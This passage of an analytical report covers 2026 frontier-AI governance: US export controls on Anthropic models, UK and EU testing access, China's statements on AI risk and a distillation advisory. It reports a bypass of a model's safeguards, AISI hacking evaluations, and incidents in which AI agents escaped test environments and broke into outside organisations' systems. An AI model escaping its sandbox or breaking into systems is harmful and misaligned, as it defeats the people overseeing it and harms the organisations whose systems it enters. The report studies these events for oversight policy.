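Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington on June 14, but by June 16 the talks were at an impasse. Two days later, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, included in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the ability was unique to one model and what would get the restrictions lifted. They offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary. One signer was Jay Obernolte, a leading Republican on AI and the main backer of the federal AI framework, who was still asking for the basic facts six days after the shutdown. In August, senators sent their own letter about model restrictions.

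On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". More than 100 US companies and federal agencies qualified, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick cited "significant progress" in addressing the risks, but Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what Anthropic had done to get approval. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, to government-approved users, while the public version stayed offline.

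Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The figure covers only that technique, and the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that kind of problem and later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

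Amazon's testers helped with the changes. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement by Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud division, says the new safeguards keep the model from giving adversaries significant new abilities. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. It would score how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass allows, how much skill it takes and how easily others could find it. Officials and companies had no such scale in June, when the two sides disagreed about whether the finding was serious or minor.

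Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of restoring the restrictions. Other companies were also affected. OpenAI had already agreed, at the administration's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government approved. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. His statement makes the order's scheme look less voluntary than it is in the text.

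### What could an outsider conclude?

On June 13 outsiders could be confident of only a few facts. Both sides accepted that someone had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had declined to withdraw the model until the government forced it to. To judge how serious the bypass was, outsiders had to decide whom to trust. The order's severity was poor evidence of severe danger, because officials had acted within about a day and had been fighting the company for months. It was also too early to call the order a pretext, because the warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which stood to lose money if the model was withdrawn.

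By July 1 the legal basis was public and Anthropic had named the models it said could match the finding. Anyone could use these models, but an outsider could not repeat the comparison without Amazon's report. The return of Fable 5 did not show who had been right, because officials could say that pressure had produced a necessary repair, and Anthropic could say that a small change had ended a needless shutdown. But the government was willing to accept public access to a model of this class with better safeguards, so it apparently did not consider the underlying technology too dangerous to release in any form.

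As of December 2026, the evidence favours Anthropic's position that Amazon's examples did not reveal an ability unique to Fable 5. Moussouris read the report and thought the same, and Anthropic made a specific claim about eight named models that Amazon and the government could both have contradicted. Herzog did not dispute the claim in the statement, and Kessler offered no technical detail against it in testimony. Whether the government had good reason to act remains unclear, because officials may have had separate information about who was using Mythos. The suspicion about a China-linked group still rests on one unnamed source.

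## What do Britain, the European Union and other US allies get to see?

As worded, the US export restrictions of June 2026 covered foreign persons everywhere, including officials of allied governments. Those governments rely on American companies, and increasingly on American officials, for much of what they know about frontier models. Some see far more than others, and legal power does not explain the difference. Britain has no law requiring developers to hand over models, but its testers published results for Mythos Preview within weeks of the model's announcement. The European Union can legally demand access, yet its cybersecurity agency had to wait until September, when it received a later version.

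### How Britain gets models before release

Britain founded UK AISI in November 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it as the first government-backed body of its kind and the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. UK AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Reuters in August 2026 that this access covered almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything comparable.

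Since the arrangement is voluntary, a company can decline to submit a model or ignore what the testers find. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records a hearing on February 25 at which Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked which regulators could block an AI system from deployment. Narayan named one clear case, the conditions that a 2025 data law places on automated decisions about people, and said that most other regulators check compliance after release. She suggested that Britain had no real system for approving AI before release like the one it has for medicines. He replied that AI was more like the internet, and that AISI's work before release complemented enforcement afterward.

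Companies benefit from cooperating with AISI because it looks for weaknesses in their safeguards and suggests fixes. Also, if the voluntary scheme works, there is less reason to make cooperation compulsory.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

The best example of the AI Security Institute's public work is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first part used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

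The second part used "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulation built around industrial control technology, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems.

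A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in 3 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence, so the rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" may be partly luck. But finishing "Cooling Tower" even once showed an ability that no earlier model had demonstrated.

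These figures could overstate or understate what Mythos Preview can do. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. But AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the cap. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July research briefing in which AISI warned that policymakers who rely on lower-budget tests risk underestimating what models can do.

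CAISI has published no comparable report on Mythos Preview, so Americans can learn more about this American model from a British agency than from their own.

AISI also withholds a good deal. Its Mythos report covers only hacking and gives no indication of whether testing began before Anthropic's announcement on April 7. In January the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. Narayan answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Narayan, 2026). The government has given only a vague total of models tested. Narayan (2025) told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested "over 30 models", and Narayan (2026) gave the same figure in April 2026. Narayan (2026) confirmed in March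 that AISI also works with the national security community, so some of its findings are probably classified.

Members of Parliament have had trouble even getting a meeting with AISI. On September 7 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

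### British ministers and committees in 2026

Narayan's public description of the danger changed during the year. In February he told the human rights committee that nobody should think of AI as "some radically new magical thing". He had just returned from an international AI summit in India, and he welcomed its focus on present harms, such as those to children, over the "super long-term risk" discussed at Bletchley Park. In late September, when an interviewer asked him about the warning from the former Anthropic researcher, he said that the risks had grown and that countries had to build their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). In an October speech he called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Mythos Preview and the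 summer's break-ins by AI agents came between his February and September statements, so public events are enough to explain the change.

The government has been less clear about legislation. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's tests had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Narayan told MPs on July 8 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In August he said the government would look at regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October ministers were struggling to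 agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Others want AISI to have legal backing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, praised AISI's technical ability in July but found it dependent on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulators. It proposed a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). That month the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its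 allies" for access, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

The Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank of England about frontier models on June 25, eleven weeks after US officials called in the heads of the big American banks. The committee published the letter on July 14 in its *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, wrote to the committee on the same subject on July 16, and the committee published that letter in September.

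### What companies must file with the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission powers that no British body has. The Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying "systemic risk". These developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

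Signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a framework describing how they manage severe risks. They must also submit a Model Report on each covered model by the time it goes on the EU market, explaining how they assessed the risks and why they judged them acceptable. They must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health.

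The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these files, so the public sees at most the summaries that companies publish. The Commission may also learn of a model late, because a Model Report is not due until the model reaches the market. A company that uses a model only internally may never have to file one.

### The powers in force since August 2, 2026

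The Commission can now demand information about a model and access to evaluate it, and can order the developer to reduce its risks. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 outside scientists can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU, and the Commission does not expect to have a European evaluation centre until 2027.

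The first major test of the EU AI Office's powers concerns AI agents that escaped. In July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon reported that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged them insufficient and used its legal power to send formal requests for more, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

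Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to leading developers around the world. They covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU.

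Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The outcome will determine whether the EU can inspect work inside a laboratory or only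 the models it releases. The question goes beyond these two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test.

### Why did the EU wait five months for Mythos?

No EU body is known to have had access to Mythos Preview itself. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing that month, citing short notice, but attended one in July. OpenAI had meanwhile given the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

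Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic for access, despite US opposition to wider distribution, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Within days Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with access, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access the company would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

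The US then imposed export restrictions. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) quotes a July 1 Commission statement that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September 10, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It did not get the newest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

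The export restrictions cannot explain the whole delay, because the Commerce Department lifted them ten weeks before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access. OpenAI was much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its September 3 release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

It is also unclear whether the new legal powers helped. A Commission spokesman quoted in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention a formal demand. But in May the Commission had warned that it would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office could enforce the law.

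### Canada, Japan and India

Canada and Japan both have AI safety institutes. If Narayan is right that only Britain and the United States see most frontier models early, those institutes mainly test models already on the market. He has an interest in presenting Britain as special, but there is no public evidence that Canada or Japan regularly gets access to models before release. Japan's 2025 AI law expects companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties. Canada's main AI bill lapsed in Parliament in January 2025.

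India, which hosted the February 2026 summit, joined Canada, Japan and more than 25 other countries and international organisations in nominating experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that risk management remained immature, with "significant evidence gaps". The report is public, so a leader who relies on it has the same information as anyone else who reads it.

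Private companies in some countries may have seen more than their governments have. In early June, Anthropic extended Mythos to another 150 companies in 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*.

| Government | Access before release | Legal power to demand information | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, voluntary | None in the June order | Recent reports mostly on Chinese models |
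| Britain | Yes, voluntary | None specific to frontier models | Some, including Mythos Preview |
| European Union | Negotiated company by company | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | None known |
| Japan | None known | Can seek cooperation, without penalties | None known on unreleased models |
| Canada | None known | None specific to frontier models as of 2025 | None known on unreleased models |
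| India | None known | None known | None known on unreleased models |

### What dependence means for allied leaders

Allied leaders depend on American companies but can get some evidence independently of them. AISI designs its own tests and reports its own scores, so a British minister can check what Anthropic claims about a model's hacking skill. But the company decides which version to provide and when. In September neither Anthropic nor the Commission had specified which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, so its findings may not apply to the version that other organisations use.

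Allied governments may also appear to confirm one another when they are relying on the same source. If London, Brussels and Tokyo all issue the same warning after briefings from the same company or US agency, their agreement adds little to the original claim. It adds much more if each has run its own tests. The Record reported, for example, that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed in December 2026 that newly found weaknesses in encryption were real, but that it had heard about them from the United States.

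Reynolds's argument shows that dependence can also shape policy. A minister who fears losing access may oppose a testing law even if he thinks the models are dangerous, so Britain's reluctance to legislate is weak evidence that its leaders consider the risk small. Europe's experience only partly supports this fear. The EU has a binding law, and its cybersecurity agency still received GPT-6 Astra within about a week. The long wait for Mythos supports Reynolds's argument better, but US restrictions and negotiations over terms also contributed to the delay.

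Washington can also use export controls like those of June to cut off access for an ally, even one on good terms with the companies. Axios reported in August that US allies were waiting to learn what was in the unpublished review framework, which may or may not give foreign governments early access. The Commission is preparing guidance on how European organisations should get access to advanced models, and its July plan calls for contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws that access. Britain's voluntary agreements are with the companies, so they offer little protection if the US orders those companies not to share a model.

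## What do China's leaders say and know about AI risk?

No public evidence suggests that Chinese officials can test American models before release, as British officials do. They learn about those models from published results, their own researchers and whatever their intelligence services collect. Outsiders know little about what China's leaders are told, because most accounts of what they hear and say come from state media.

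### Which risks does Xi Jinping name?

The Politburo, a body of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI on April 25, 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. The official summary, which Georgetown University's CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about catching up. Xi wanted China to achieve superiority in AI, improve its own chips and software, and use AI to speed up scientific research. He also mentioned AI's risks, and called for new laws and for monitoring of its dangers. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted by Stanford University, notes that the fullest public account is a report by the state news agency, Xinhua. Xinhua's editors could have left out any more alarming remarks Xi may have made.

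Xi said more in a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, which Xinhua published in full the same day (Xi, 2026). He asked how people will "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often make about US limits on chip sales. He did not mention extinction, biological weapons or cyberattacks in his four main points.

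Whether Xi had loss of control in mind depends on what he meant by "control". Chinese policy documents often call for AI to be *kekong*, or "controllable". The same word appears in a stock phrase for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, so a promise of "controllable" AI may have little to do with AI escaping its operators. Xi's phrase "always under human control" is closer to what AI safety researchers worry about. It shows that he considers loss of control worth mentioning, but not how likely he thinks it is.

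Other leaders have used similar language. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes. Wang Yi, the foreign minister and a Politburo member, said in October 2026 that China and the United States should keep AI's development under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But when American company heads called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fear-mongering", Axios reported. Trump called the danger a hoax that same week. Both governments rejected a slowdown, although Xi and Wang spoke publicly about human control.

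The policy documents put more weight on using AI than on restraining it. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Its passage on safety names opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic discrimination, which are ordinary problems of existing products. Party leaders also care about AI's effect on their own power. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) infers from an official summary of a November 2025 session on the internet that Xi sees AI more as a help than a threat to Party control online, though Xi has not said so himself.

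### What the safety governance framework covers

Chinese technical officials have been much more explicit than Xi. In September 2024 TC260, a national standards committee that works closely with the cyberspace regulator, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It listed the risk that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It also covered cyberattacks and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second version in September 2025 added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles.

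The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It shows that people inside the Chinese system wrote down the most extreme risks and that the government was willing to publish them. By 2024, a leader who wanted to know about loss of control could have read about it in an official document, but it is unknown whether Xi or his colleagues did.

### How does information reach the leadership?

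Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion have had to assess its security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this filing. The requirement gives officials a legal power that neither the US nor the UK government has, which is to test a model with questions before the public uses it, even if the company objects.

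The tests mostly concern what a model is willing to say. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covering discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets. Companies must compile at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95% of the questions they are supposed to refuse. The tests don't measure hacking ability, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws could pass. The rules also exempt research and internal use, so a company doesn't have to file a dangerous model that it hasn't offered to the public. Leaders probably learn a good deal about censorship from the filing system and much less about the abilities that alarmed US officials in 2026.

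State-backed laboratories have done broader tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an evaluation of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. None of the models crossed the laboratory's "red lines", though some crossed its lower warning thresholds. These tests resemble UK AISI's work, but they covered models that were already available. A network of Chinese universities and institutes, launched in February 2025, represents China abroad as a counterpart to the Western testing institutes. CAISI tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities with their safeguards removed, and there is no public record of a Chinese state body doing the same. China would have reason to classify such tests, so they may exist.

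Scientists have some direct access to China's top leaders. The newsletter Sinocism identified the expert who briefed the April 2025 Politburo session as Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. His lecture is not public, so what he told them about risk is not publicly known. Two other Chinese scientists, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Outside analysts often infer from the standing of such scientists that their concerns reach the leadership, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

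Company heads also meet leaders. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and with Xi the following month. The official accounts of those meetings were about the economy. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had warned senior officials in Beijing that a superintelligence could run China in place of the Communist Party, and that the warning had made an impression on them. His is the only account, and he may have overestimated his effect on them.

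### The US-China talks of 2026

US and Chinese officials discussed AI at least four times between July and November 2026. Almost everything known about the July meetings, held in Chengdu, China, comes from unnamed sources. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, three people said that US Commerce Department officials had complained about Chinese developers collecting the outputs of American models. One US official said the Chinese side defended this as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Cyberspace Administration of China responded to Reuters, so there is no Chinese account of the meetings.

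On September 20, Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. Bessent had told Axios beforehand that he was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected the talks to cover open and closed models. Xinhua's report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained one sentence on AI, which recorded only that the talks had taken place. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called this the first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations but did not describe its content. Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk.

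Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced an agreement on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's term, though the Chinese text kept "AI". Because the two sides' accounts differed on something this simple, either side's description of a private conversation about risk calls for some caution.

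On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

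Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, edited by Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would greatly extend that promise. China has not confirmed the broader agreement, so the only evidence for it is Bessent's summary.

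The incident channel could also create a new gap between what governments know and what the public knows. If an American company's agents escaped again and Washington used the channel, Chinese officials might hear about it before American voters did. Neither government has promised to publish the alerts.

### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model thousands or millions of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The method is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

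On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale, that is, training their own models on the American models' answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies write that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using resellers that hid who was asking. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. One of their recommendations is that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied data are less useful.

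The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models each company used and the skills it copied. They don't include the account records or intelligence behind the agencies' conclusions, but readers can check some of the dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, both after that period. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It later updated both, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions and been careless about the period. The accusation may still be true, but the error is a reason to want the evidence for the agencies' other claims.

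The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on public sale for only about three days in June before the export restrictions took it offline, and for about two weeks in July before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but it must already have done most of the training.

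### How much does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, China's commerce ministry accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

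Public records confirm that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers doing similar work (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). The researchers published these methods themselves, so discovering them took no secret intelligence. But the papers cannot show how much of a leading commercial model's ability came from American answers.

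The volume of copied data doesn't show how much the copying helped, either. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But a worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results. American companies can count suspicious requests but cannot see what happened to the answers, and the Chinese companies that could run the comparison have little reason to publish it.

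How much Chinese companies depend on copying American models through distillation matters for the debate about slowing down. If they depend on it heavily, a slower American frontier would also slow China, which weakens the argument that a pause would give China the lead. They could still catch up during a long pause, however, and then advance on their own. If distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese developers are more capable of advancing independently, and the fear of being overtaken is better founded. US officials who describe distillation as the core of China's strategy therefore make the case for tighter security at American companies, but weaken one of their own arguments for speed.

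### Does secrecy make a race worse?

The American case for developing AI quickly has long rested partly on assessments that the public cannot read. Senators heard about adversaries' AI in their classified briefing in 2023, and in September 2026 the administration was still citing a fierce race with China when it rejected calls to slow down. The public can check some of China's progress because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. For example, the British and American test of Kimi K3 showed that it was well behind the best American models at hacking. Secret assessments could add information about unreleased models, hidden stocks of chips or military projects, any of which might decide a race.

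Chinese planners face a similar problem with American companies' unreleased models and the NSA's classified threshold. A cautious official in Beijing could easily conclude from the NSA's role that the United States is preparing to use the models as weapons, even if the testing is defensive.

People who think secrecy feeds a race argue that each side assumes the worst when it lacks such information. The American "missile gap" is the best-known precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged that belief with boasts. Once in office, Kennedy sped up American missile programmes. In September 1961 a secret intelligence estimate, based partly on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. If both sides had known the numbers earlier,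 Kennedy would have had a weaker case for a build-up.

But disclosure can help the rival. Publishing those photographs would have revealed to Moscow what American satellites could see, and Washington kept the satellite programme classified until 1995. If the NSA explained how it had identified a distillation campaign, the company responsible could change its methods. Even announcing that a model has a new ability shows competitors that the ability is achievable and worth pursuing.

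More information may also fail to calm a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take extreme risks than a team that knows nothing. The model is simple, assumes that the winner takes everything, and applies best when the race is close. In the missile case, the truth would have been reassuring because one side was far ahead.

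Sharing safety information is less risky than sharing information about progress. American and Chinese testers could exchange methods for detecting an agent that escapes its test environment without revealing how capable their best models are. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November could work this way. But the two kinds of information are difficult to keep separate, because a good test for dangerous hacking also helps developers improve a model's hacking ability, and because officials on each side will want to know why the other chose to share a particular method.

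## Should the government's AI tests and review rules be secret?

When the US government keeps information secret from Beijing, it also keeps it from most Americans. This secrecy became a domestic dispute in the summer of 2026, when critics on the left and the right wanted the government to publish more of its test results for AI models and more of its rules for reviewing models before release.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

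On June 9, a week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

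In a letter dated June 26 and released on June 30, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). That wording left room for some secrecy. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also accepted that foreign states might steal or sabotage American technology, praised the NSA's expertise, and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

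CAISI's halt in publishing research was either partial or brief. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its joint report with Britain on Kimi K3 six days later. NIST's publication list also includes later guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) therefore overstated the halt by reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

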